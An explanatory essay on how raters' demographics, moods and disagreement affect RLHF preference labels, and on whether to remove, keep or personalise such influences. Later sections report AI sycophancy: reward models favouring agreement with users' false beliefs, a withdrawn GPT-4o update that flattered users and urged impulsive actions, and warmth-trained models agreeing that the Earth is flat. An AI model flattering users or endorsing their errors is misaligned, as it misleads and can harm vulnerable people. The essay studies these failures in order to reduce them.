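Running 20,700 sessions of 15 minutes would cost about £62,000 at £12 an hour, the wage Kirk and colleagues paid. That is a lot for many academic studies but little for a large AI company. Preparing the materials could be harder, because researchers would have to write and check 600 replies to cover 50 prompts in three tones and four languages. The experiment would also cover only one kind of prompt, and comparing emotional prompts with factual ones would double the number of cells to 72.

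## How much does grouping raters by country or background explain?

If a developer recruits raters without regard to background, a small group may supply too few labels for anyone to notice that its members judge replies differently. Researchers can avoid this by stratifying. They recruit a set number of raters from each group, such as 100 from each of four countries, and calculate results for each group as well as for everyone together.

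For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected many safety ratings for each chatbot conversation and kept the distribution of ratings within each demographic group, instead of merging them into one label. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed these ratings, which 252 people in the United States and India gave to 1,340 conversations. In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would be there when the user got back. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters.

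A majority label would have hidden that difference. But race didn't determine the answers, since seven Black raters didn't call the conversation unsafe and nine White raters did. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, so most conversations probably divided the groups less.

### Different averages, overlapping groups

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people in each of two countries how warm a chatbot should be, from 0 to 100. The averages are 60 and 54, and in both countries the answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. The difference is 6.7 times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

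The two populations still overlap almost completely. A randomly chosen person from the first country will want more warmth than a randomly chosen person from the second only 58% of the time. In the second country, 38% of people want more warmth than the average person in the first. Country accounts for about 2% of the variation in the answers. A large sample can make a tiny difference statistically significant, so researchers also have to compare the difference with how much people vary within each group.

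### Separating groups, raters and replies

A mixed-effects model makes this comparison by dividing each rating into parts:

y_ij = μ + γ_g + u_i + v_j + e_ij

Here y_ij is rater i's rating of reply j, and μ is the overall average. The group effect γ_g is how far the rater's group tends to be from that average, u_i is how far the rater tends to be from their group, and v_j is how far the reply's ratings tend to be from those of the average reply. The residual e_ij is whatever remains. Suppose the overall average is 3.5, German raters average 0.1 lower, one German rater tends to rate 0.4 higher than other Germans, and a reply tends to be rated 0.6 higher than the average reply. The model predicts a rating of 4.4. If the rater gives a 4, the residual is −0.4.

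The model estimates a separate number for each group (a fixed effect). It treats raters and replies as samples from larger populations (random effects) and estimates how much each population varies. Researchers can then calculate what share of the variation comes from each source.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used a model of this kind without a term for demographic groups. In their first experiment, 641 people each rated five pieces of relationship advice from a pool of 100, half written by people and half by GPT-4. Some participants read that a human had written the advice, some that an AI had, and some nothing about the author. The model allowed for the real author and the stated one, and divided the rest of the variation as follows:

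| Judgement of the advice | Rater | Text | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 28.6% | 19.1% | 52.2% |
| Cognitive empathy (recognising feelings) | 27.3% | 21.5% | 51.2% |
| Emotional empathy (sharing feelings) | 32.2% | 18.8% | 49.0% |
| Motivational empathy (wanting to help) | 29.2% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

The ratings therefore depended more on the rater than on the text. But differences between raters reflect how they use the scale as well as their taste. They can also reflect mood, because people typically finished the whole task in about nine minutes, too short a time to distinguish someone in a good mood from someone who is always generous. People who were more positive about AI gave higher ratings on all four questions, while age and self-reported empathy had no significant effect.

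The residual contains both slips and personal reactions to particular texts, such as a recently divorced rater's dislike of a breezy remark about break-ups. The model couldn't separate the two because each person rated each text only once. These personal reactions matter most for preference labels, because u_i and γ_g, like the intercept in a rating, cancel out when a rater compares two replies. To learn whether Germans and Americans prefer different replies, researchers have to add a term for how each group reacts to each kind of reply.

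### The same replies, rated by Americans and Germans

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), looked for group differences among 1,095 people, including 563 living in the United States and 525 in Germany. Each person rated five replies drawn at random from the same pool of 1,761, so differences between groups couldn't come from having asked different questions. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each reply was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or biased by gender stereotypes, producing 27,375 ratings.

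The prompts were about gender, and some were hostile. The replies came from an uncensored model, chosen so that some would be offensive. When one user asked why Australian women were "so aggressive and stupid", the reply treated the insult as true and offered reasons.

Ali and colleagues used a mixed-effects model for ordered answers, with country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity as fixed effects and participant and "context" as random effects. Context seems to mean which of five instructions the chatbot had received, such as to answer as an empathetic person or as a Republican voter. If so, the residual includes differences between individual replies.

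According to the paper, Black participants rated the replies 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, and conservatives rated them 27% higher than liberals did. These figures sound like differences in average ratings, but the extended version of the same title (2025) shows that they are odds ratios. The team had also merged the five points of the scale into three (agree, neutral and disagree). The last column of the table converts the odds ratios into percentages, supposing that half of the comparison group agreed:

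| Groups compared | Statement about the reply | Odds ratio | Agreement, if 50% of the comparison group agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Conservative and liberal | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black and White | Sensitive and open | 1.58 | 61% |
| Conservative and liberal | Sensitive and open | 1.28 | 56% |
| Men and women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
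| Men and women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Aged 51–60 and 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

A "44% higher" rating is thus a difference of about nine percentage points. Germans and Americans didn't differ significantly on any of the five questions. The model produced 70 estimates for demographic groups, and these seven were significant. Chance alone would produce three or four on average. The result for Black participants' ratings of emotional awareness (p = 0.001) is less likely to be a fluke than the one for conservatives (p = 0.01).

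A habit of agreeing with every statement can't easily explain either result, because both groups would then also have agreed more often that the replies were toxic and stereotyped. Their odds ratios on those two questions were close to 1 (1.02 and 1.00 for Black participants, 0.94 and 1.04 for conservatives). The groups could still have applied different standards or understood emotional awareness differently. If an angry user gets an angry reply, one rater may think the chatbot has recognised the user's anger, and another may think it has handled the anger badly. People also rated as toxic 20.8% of the replies they considered emotionally aware. The ratings show that the groups answered differently, but not whether they noticed different things in the replies.

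People within each group disagreed a lot. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. If background explained most of the disagreement, people who shared a background would agree much more than this. Ali and colleagues don't report alpha for all participants together, which would show whether grouping them raised agreement at all. The figure for Black participants is also rough, because about three people rated each reply, so by chance only around 100 replies would have had two or more Black raters.

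### Models trained on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies from 0 to 1. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants' ratings, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's.

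GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness, and its standard may be closer to that of the White and liberal participants. We therefore can't conclude that Black users would find the models trained on White participants' ratings more emotionally aware. Two human experts mostly agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 50 replies, but the team didn't ask people from each group to judge the models trained on their group's ratings.

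All seven models also learned from the same participants. Using several models shows that the result doesn't depend on any single model, but a different sample of Black and White participants might have produced a different gap. Training models on participants randomly divided into groups of the same size would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

The team also trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, processed in different ways. The table shows how much the average toxicity score changed compared with the untrained models:

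| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five points | −0.242 |
| All ratings, merged into three points | −0.225 |
| Agree or disagree only, without neutral ratings | −0.198 |
| Average rating of each reply | −0.229 |
| Majority rating of each reply | −0.158 |
| One rater per reply, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

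The five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point ones. The team merged the five points into two after collecting the ratings, so the difference comes from discarding detail. People might answer differently if they had only two options to begin with.

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than taking the majority. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, but there are simpler explanations for part of the result. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the replies, so requiring unanimity left little to train on. There was often no majority either, because three raters choosing among five options can easily give three different answers. The team broke these ties at random, which may be why the majority rule did little better than choosing one rater. Averaging hides who disagreed but worked almost as well as keeping every rating, so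 the main benefit may have come from preserving intermediate values.

### How little background predicts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, measured how much raters' backgrounds explain differences in their ratings of the same text. They used DICES and two datasets about offensive language, D3CODE (which compares raters across cultures, with about 33 ratings per text) and POPQUORN (about nine per text). No single trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in ratings of the same text in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Raters agreed with each other 63–71% of the time, and sharing a background changed this by at most 3.1 percentage points.

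Earlier results for DICES look very different. In Homan and colleagues' 2023 analysis, the fixed effects explained 28.1% of the variation, but they included the phase of data collection as well as race, gender, age and education. Phase was associated with the largest differences, and the third phase used different conversations. A model with only rater and conversation effects explained 58.8%, and adding all the fixed effects raised this to only 60.4%. The simpler model had therefore attributed most of the 28.1% to individual raters and conversations.

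The percentages also depend on what variation researchers include. In the PluriHarms data, Li and colleagues found that ten demographic and psychological traits significantly predicted harm ratings but explained only 2.3% of the variance. A larger model with 24 predictors explained 6.9%. The prompts ranged from harmless to dangerous, so most of the variance came from differences between prompts, which raters' traits could not have explained. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by analyzing only the variation within each text.

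Other research before 2025 had mixed results. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites work that linked raters' age, gender, race and education to their judgements of offensiveness and politeness, but also a 2023 analysis of eight datasets in which such traits explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. Both findings can be true, as the example of the two countries shows. According to *Beyond Demographics* (2025), effects also seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic remarks. Race might therefore matter much more when rating a joke about lynching than when rating advice about a dead father's bank account.

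### The ecological fallacy

Drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages is called the ecological fallacy. It can even reverse the direction of a relationship. Suppose raters choose the warm reply to the bereaved user this often:

| | Religious raters | Secular raters | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 (70% religious) | 60% | 70% | 63% |
| Country 2 (30% religious) | 40% | 50% | 47% |

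Raters in the more religious country like warm replies more on average, but within each country, religious raters like them less than non-religious raters do. A developer who saw only the country averages might give religious users warmer replies, which would be a mistake in both countries.

Wang and colleagues explain why group differences can be clear in averages but almost useless for predicting one person's judgement. They divide a judgement into a baseline for the text, a shift for the rater's background, and a remainder specific to the rater. Averaging n raters from the same background divides the variance of the remainder by n but leaves the shift unchanged. In the earlier example, the standard deviation falls from 20 points for one person to 2 for the average of 100 people, while the countries still differ by six points.

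In one study, language models predicted raters' judgements with and without information about the raters' backgrounds. This information hardly improved predictions for individuals, and balanced accuracy stayed at about 59%. It did improve estimates of how many people would find a text offensive. The mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128 when the models also reasoned about how background might matter.

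Part of that improvement may not come from information about the groups. A model given no information about the raters has little basis for predicting different answers for them, so it overestimates how much they agree. Any varied set of profiles might make its predictions more varied, which could be tested by randomly shuffling the profiles among the raters. The models did predict the direction of some group differences slightly better than chance. In one case, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese rater would find a text about a historically sensitive topic offensive, although Japanese raters generally called fewer texts offensive than other raters did.

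Averaging also helps explain why *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) found a much larger effect of country. The study compared the survey answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European, with those of ten language models. Depending on the model, country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in how closely people's answers matched the model's. Each person's score was an average over dozens of questions, which had already cancelled out much of the individual variation that country doesn't explain. The participants were also giving opinions on social and political matters, not rating AI responses. When the researchers used only questions about personal values, country explained much less for most of the models.

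### Small groups and unrepresentative samples

Several traits together should describe people better than one. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender alone, but South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a safety problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Grouping them all as Asian women would have combined these opposite tendencies.

Each added trait divides the raters into smaller groups. Two genders, eight racial categories, three age groups and two levels of education make 96 combinations, or an average of fewer than three raters per combination in a sample of 252. Only ten of Homan and colleagues' raters were Indigenous. In Ali and colleagues' study, the odds ratio for emotional awareness was 1.44 for both the 138 Black participants and the 23 Middle Eastern and North African participants, but it wasn't statistically significant for the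 smaller group.

Multilevel models can make estimates for small cells more stable by pulling them towards the overall average. In a simple version, the weight on a cell's own average is:

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of raters in the cell, σ is the standard deviation between people within cells, and τ is the standard deviation between the cells' true averages. If σ is 20 and τ is 5, a cell of 100 raters gets a weight of 0.86 and a cell of ten gets 0.38. If those ten raters average 10 points above everyone else, the model estimates that their group is only 3.8 points higher. This prevents a few unusual raters from determining their group's estimate, but it also makes a small group that really is different look more like the majority.

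A sample can also contain groups in different proportions from the population. Post-stratification corrects for this by giving each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 90 of 100 raters are young and ten are old, while the population is 60% young and 40% old. Each young rater gets a weight of 0.67 and each old rater a weight of 4. If 50% of the young raters and 80% of the old ones choose the warm reply, weighting raises the overall share who choose it from 53% to 62%.

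The correction makes the estimate less precise, because ten people now account for 40% of it. By a standard formula, the weighted sample provides only as much information as 50 equally weighted raters. The weighted estimate is also accurate only if the ten resemble other old people, which is doubtful if they all do paid work online.

Wightman and colleagues weighted each survey sample to represent its country. When they reweighted the samples to give the countries similar mixes of traits such as age, education and religion, the differences between countries barely shrank. Most of those differences must therefore come from something else about the countries, or from how people there answer surveys.

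### Estimating individuals

A developer can also try to learn each rater's preferences directly. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an early method from 2022, Jury Learning, which uses a text and a rater's background and identity to predict how that rater would label the text. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, such as half women and half men, and the system combines the predicted labels of raters who fit it.

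Background may add little once a model can identify the individual rater. In a 2023 experiment that the same paper describes, Orlikowski and colleagues gave a model separate components for groups such as people aged 25–34. This model did no better than one without those components or one whose groups had been shuffled at random. The 2026 paper reports that richer combinations of traits do contribute substantially. But a detailed enough combination may fit only one rater in the dataset, so the model could be learning that person's habits instead of the effect of their background. Testing the model on raters who weren't in its training data would help rule this out.

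Some methods represent variation between raters without identifying them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every rater's label to predict a distribution of scores for each reply. These models were better than standard ones at recognising pairs of replies on which raters disagreed (their AUC was 0.16 higher).

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, instead let the strength of preferences vary. They noticed that models trained by ordinary direct preference optimization tended to favour the chosen replies less strongly for education groups with few raters. The overall average hid this because larger groups supplied most of the comparisons. Their method replaces the single β that multiplies the score gap with a range of values:

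P(A preferred to B) = average of σ(β(r_A − r_B)) over the distribution of β

On PRISM, this improved the average result across subgroups without group labels in training. But because β is always positive, everyone still shares one ranking, as they do when each rater has their own β.

Learning individual preferences requires several judgements from each person, which a developer won't have for a new user, so group averages can serve as a first guess. If ratings vary as they did for overall quality in Festor and colleagues' experiment, the weighting formula gives a person's own average two-thirds of the weight after five ratings and almost 90% after 20. This applies to how generously someone rates. Learning which replies they prefer could take longer.

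## Should these influences be removed before training?

Training can turn a slight preference in the labels into a strong tendency in the chatbot, so even a small emotional or cultural influence on raters can matter. Developers have to decide whether to remove that influence, keep it or adapt the chatbot to each user.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this happens when users state a false belief. Some of the model's possible replies agree with the belief, and the rest correct it. As in the calculation by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, training multiplies the odds of agreement by a factor that depends on the reward scores and on λ, the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point:

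new odds of agreement = old odds of agreement × (M_agree / M_correct)

M_agree is the average of e^(r/λ) over the agreeing replies, where r is a reply's reward score. M_correct is the same average over the correcting replies.

Suppose 30% of replies agree before training, and all of them score 0.2 higher than the correcting replies. A reward model would learn that gap if raters chose agreement 55% of the time. If λ is 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 1.22 and agreement reaches 34%. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4 and agreement reaches 76%. Even with λ at 0.1, a model that had agreed only once in 1,000 replies would still agree less than 1% of the time, so training has the most effect where the model already gave both kinds of reply fairly often.

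Training can increase agreement even when agreeing replies score lower on average. Suppose the correcting replies all score 0.5, while 95% of the agreeing replies score 0 and the other 5% score 5. The agreeing replies then average 0.25. With λ at 10, agreement falls slightly below 30%, but with λ at 1 it rises to 69%, because the few replies that score 5 make up most of M_agree.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a wrong answer the user was leaning towards. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, the answers became more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others.

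The reward models discouraged agreement with the user's mistake on most prompts but rewarded it on a large minority. The experiment can't show whether human raters were responsible, because the researchers didn't examine the labels used to train the reward models. The derivation applies to any feature that a reward model rewards, including warmth or a cultural value.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

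OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

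OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release and decided to trust the users' response. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

OpenAI's update is the clearest public case of user approval contributing to a harmful change in a widely used chatbot. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the effect of each change. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the thumbs-up signal may have caused only part of the problem.

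### Models trained to be warmer

A developer might hope to reward warmth without rewarding agreement. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style affects accuracy. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to preserve the content, and trained five models to imitate the rewrites. They compared the warm models with the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

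Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four tasks was between 4.9 and 8.6 points. The gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users said they were sad and 11 points when they stated a false belief. In one example, a user who felt down suggested that the Earth was flat, and the warm model agreed.

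The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the replies. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the extra training alone probably didn't cause the warm models' errors. Shorter answers also explained little of the difference. Most warm models still did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

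Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models on rewritten replies rather than preference labels, so their experiment doesn't show how much warmer training on raters' choices would make a model, or whether it would cause the same errors. All five models also date from 2024. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason to check accuracy whenever they change a chatbot's tone.

### The case for removing the influences

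Removing an influence is easiest to defend when it has nothing to do with the replies or the people who will read them. If raters have spent hours reading about abuse and then choose the most soothing reply to every prompt, the developer learns little from their distress about what a user with a lost parking permit needs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal a shift they all share.

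Developers can try to prevent such influences instead of estimating and subtracting them. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend practice rounds and short tasks, or long ones split into small chunks, to reduce errors from fatigue. Developers can do this without knowing what a tired rater would have chosen after a rest.

Another option is to correct the reward by subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief, as Shapira and colleagues propose. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is λ × ln(M_agree / M_correct), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example with a constant gap, this comes to 0.2, the same as the advantage that agreeing replies had. They proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The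 penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model might learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the detector misses.

The penalty makes sense for false beliefs because more agreement with them is clearly worse. There is no similar standard for how warm a chatbot should be. A developer could stop training from making it warmer, but there is no reason to assume the earlier level was right, and there is no culturally neutral baseline either.

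### The case for keeping them

If people disagree because they have different experiences or values, removing the disagreement makes the data less accurate. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks with one observable answer, such as counting words, from tasks that require people to draw on their own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Disagreement in the first kind of task is an error, but in the second it can show how people's beliefs differ.

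A study of violence on television illustrates the danger of forcing agreement. Its researchers defined violence so strictly that the people labelling programmes agreed closely. But few viewers would have accepted the resulting labels, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights.

Kraus and Kroll don't recommend keeping every answer, because even on subjective tasks some answers are slips or misreadings. Keeping disagreement also leaves the developer to decide whose view the chatbot should follow. Jury learning, a 2022 method by Gordon and colleagues, makes that decision explicit by having the developer choose whose predicted judgements count.

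Suppose every recently bereaved rater would choose the warm reply about the father's bank account, but only a third of other raters would. A jury of 12 with no recently bereaved members would choose the plain reply by eight votes to four. If six of the 12 were recently bereaved, the warm reply would win by the same margin. Neither result is neutral, but anyone who knows the jury's make-up can argue about whether that make-up was fair.

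### The case for adapting to each person

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a single reward model serves an "average user" who may not exist. Someone with unusual tastes in formality, detail and tone gets replies that match none of them. A chatbot that learned each person's preferences could serve that user better without making replies worse for anyone else. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models, but these results don't show that personalised emotional support is good for people.

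*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* provides evidence that people want different things. The study analysed what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus, others wanted all sides of an argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought chatbots suppressed. Friendliness and care came next, at 23%.

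Of the 15% of participants who mentioned whether a chatbot should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against and the rest had mixed feelings. One person found human-like AI "very creepy", while another knew that a chatbot has no feelings but thought "a false compassion would go a long way". Many also set conditions that a choice between two replies can't record, for instance that a chatbot should never sound human unless the user asks.

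The answers were brief, about 40 words on average, so people who didn't mention warmth may still have wanted it. Two researchers who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately on what people had asked for (a kappa of 0.49). People also don't always choose what they say they want. In a check of 50 PRISM conversations, the researchers found two in which the participant had picked the reply with the most factual mistakes.

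### Letting the purpose decide

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers first have to decide what role raters play. Raters who act as an *extension* of the developer apply its standards to cases it has no time to judge. Raters who provide *evidence* help the developer learn facts or what a community thinks. Raters who have *authority* represent the public and have some right to decide how the chatbot behaves, even if the developer disagrees.

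Suppose a rater who buried a parent last month finds the plain reply to the bereaved user hurtful. Whether this reaction is an error depends on the rater's role:

| Role | Question for the rater | The rater's hurt reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply would the company prefer? | An error, if the company wants brief answers |
| Evidence about facts | Which reply gives correct advice about the account? | An error, because it has no bearing on banking rules |
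| Evidence about preferences | Which reply would bereaved people find kinder? | Useful information |
| Authority | Which reply should the chatbot give? | A legitimate reason for the rater's vote |

The raters' role also affects how a developer should choose them and check their work. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and favoured contractors who agreed with them. Choosing contractors this way would defeat the purpose if they were supposed to represent the public. Low agreement between raters is a warning sign when they are judging a fact, but is expected when they represent people with different views.

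Passing moods can still distort the judgement of raters with authority. An election counts even if voters aren't calm, and the moods of a large, representative group may roughly cancel out. But if the work distresses everyone on the panel, the panel no longer represents the public in its usual state.

Coyne recommends using separate procedures to judge different qualities of a reply, instead of asking only which reply is better. Experts could judge whether a medical dosage is right, and a representative panel could decide whether a chatbot should take sides on a political controversy. For style, such as an excited or neutral tone, Coyne favours extension, partly because companies have a right to decide how their products speak.

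But Coyne also treats whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a question about a community's standards, which calls for evidence. An excited reply to a Japanese user could raise both questions at once. Someone also has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles should settle that too, so the framework clarifies the developer's choices but doesn't make all of them.

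### Emotional support: what ordinary raters miss

Suppose a user writes that their manager is trying to force them out. A supportive reply could acknowledge how stressful this feels, suggest other explanations for the manager's behaviour, or agree that the manager is acting in bad faith. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call these behaviours soothing, reframing and endorsing in *What Users Cannot See*.

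In one experiment, GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other language models scored the replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing than the default, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. But the friend endorsed the user's view more than the default did (by 0.21), while the therapist endorsed it less (by 0.10).

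The researchers then had 94 American adults without clinical training judge 90 of the replies. Each person read one post and all three replies to it, in random order. Two clinically trained raters also judged 60 of the replies without knowing which role had produced them. The table compares the three kinds of judge:

| Behaviour | Agreement between the two trained raters (kappa) | Agreement of each model with the trained raters' average (kappa) | Cases found by both trained raters that most untrained raters also found |
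|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.67 and 0.72 | 86% |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.71 and 0.65 | 67% |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.65 | 60% |

The untrained raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a 0-to-4 scale. A developer who collected only these ratings would not learn that the two kinds of reply treated the user's accusations differently.

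Chi and colleagues conclude that untrained raters have a blind spot for endorsement. That is plausible, but the 60% is only 18 of 30 cases. Its confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%, so endorsement may be no harder to spot than reframing. The trained raters also agreed only modestly about endorsement. Language models could help check large numbers of replies, but agreeing with the average of two people who often disagreed doesn't prove that the models were right.

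Endorsement isn't always a mistake either, because the manager may be treating the user unfairly. The study didn't measure what happened to anyone who received these replies, and its raters read about other people's troubles.

Removing every emotional influence from the labels would be a mistake, because it would also remove information about which replies comfort people. Keeping a single overall rating would be little better, because it wouldn't show which replies endorsed the user's view. It could also reward endorsement, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated affirming replies above disapproving ones. Following Coyne's advice, a developer could ask people in distress which replies comfort them and ask trained raters which replies treat an uncertain accusation as fact. The therapist replies were more soothing than the default and endorsed less, which suggests that a reply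 can comfort people while endorsing their views less.

### A question that divides cultures

Suppose a user asks whether to move a frail father into a care home or take him in. One reply stresses duty to parents, and the other stresses the user's right to their own life. In country 1, 70% of people prefer the reply about duty, and in country 2, 30% do.

If a developer averages equal numbers of labels from both countries, each reply wins half the time and gets the same score. Training then leaves the chatbot's existing leaning unchanged. If country 2 supplies three-quarters of the labels, 40% of raters prefer the reply about duty. Training with λ at 0.1 would then reduce that reply to less than 2% of answers, assuming both replies start out equally common.

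Separate models for each country would do better. With the same λ, each would nearly always give the reply that 70% of its country's users prefer. If the countries had equal numbers of users, a single model that always gave the same reply would suit only half of them. But with separate models, 30% of users in each country would still get the reply they liked less, and the developer would have to decide which model an emigrant should use. Real models may also differ from each other much less than these, as Ali and colleagues' group-trained models did.

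A personalised chatbot could in principle give every user the reply they prefer, but in the care-home question it would adapt only to the child, even though the father also has an interest in the answer. Gârbacea would let users personalise tone, format and level of detail freely, require safeguards for topics that involve values, and keep facts and protections for other people the same for everyone. The care-home question involves both the user's values and another person's welfare.

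Under Coyne's framework, this can't be treated as a search for the correct answer either, because reasonable people disagree and no independent standard shows who is right. The company could decide for itself or ask a representative panel. The panel might favor neither duty nor independence, and decide that the chatbot should explain both options and ask what the father wants.

### Moods, flattery and personalisation

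Critics of personalisation object that a chatbot could mistake the effects of a bad week for a lasting preference. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as level of detail, should change with the situation. A system can therefore learn different preferences at different speeds and ask the user when it is unsure.

For example, a chatbot could keep two estimates of how much sympathy a user wants, from 0 to 1. One moves 20% of the way towards each new choice, and the other moves 2%. If a user who normally wants none chooses the most sympathetic reply five times in a row, the fast estimate rises to 0.67 and the slow one to 0.10. The chatbot could use the fast estimate for the current conversation and the slow one for conversations next month. This works for a bad day, but several months of depression would change both estimates.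 The chatbot couldn't tell from the choices alone whether the user's taste had changed or the user needed help.

Flattery is a harder problem because people may enjoy it consistently. Shapira and colleagues suspect that labels favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, since that person is likely to believe any mistakes in the prompt. They haven't tested this, but when a chatbot learns from its own user's approval, the user always both writes the prompt and judges the reply.

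Gârbacea accepts that such a system could manipulate people or lock them into their current values by never challenging them, but replies that giving everyone the majority's preferences also manipulates people, by making them more alike. That comparison is weak, because a chatbot without a profile of a user can't target that user's particular fears. The proposed safeguards are more convincing. Users could inspect, correct and delete what the chatbot had learned about them, and facts would stay the same for everyone.

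However, keeping facts fixed while personalising tone may be difficult. Gârbacea considers tone clearly suitable for personalisation, but Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models made more factual errors, especially with sad users. A developer would have to test the accuracy of every tone it offers, including with users who are upset or mistaken.

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that a single default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users, and planned to let people choose between several personalities. A deliberately chosen setting is less likely to reflect a passing mood than a profile built from someone's reactions. People can also use a setting to express conditions such as "friendly, but tell me when I'm wrong", which they can't do with a thumbs-up.
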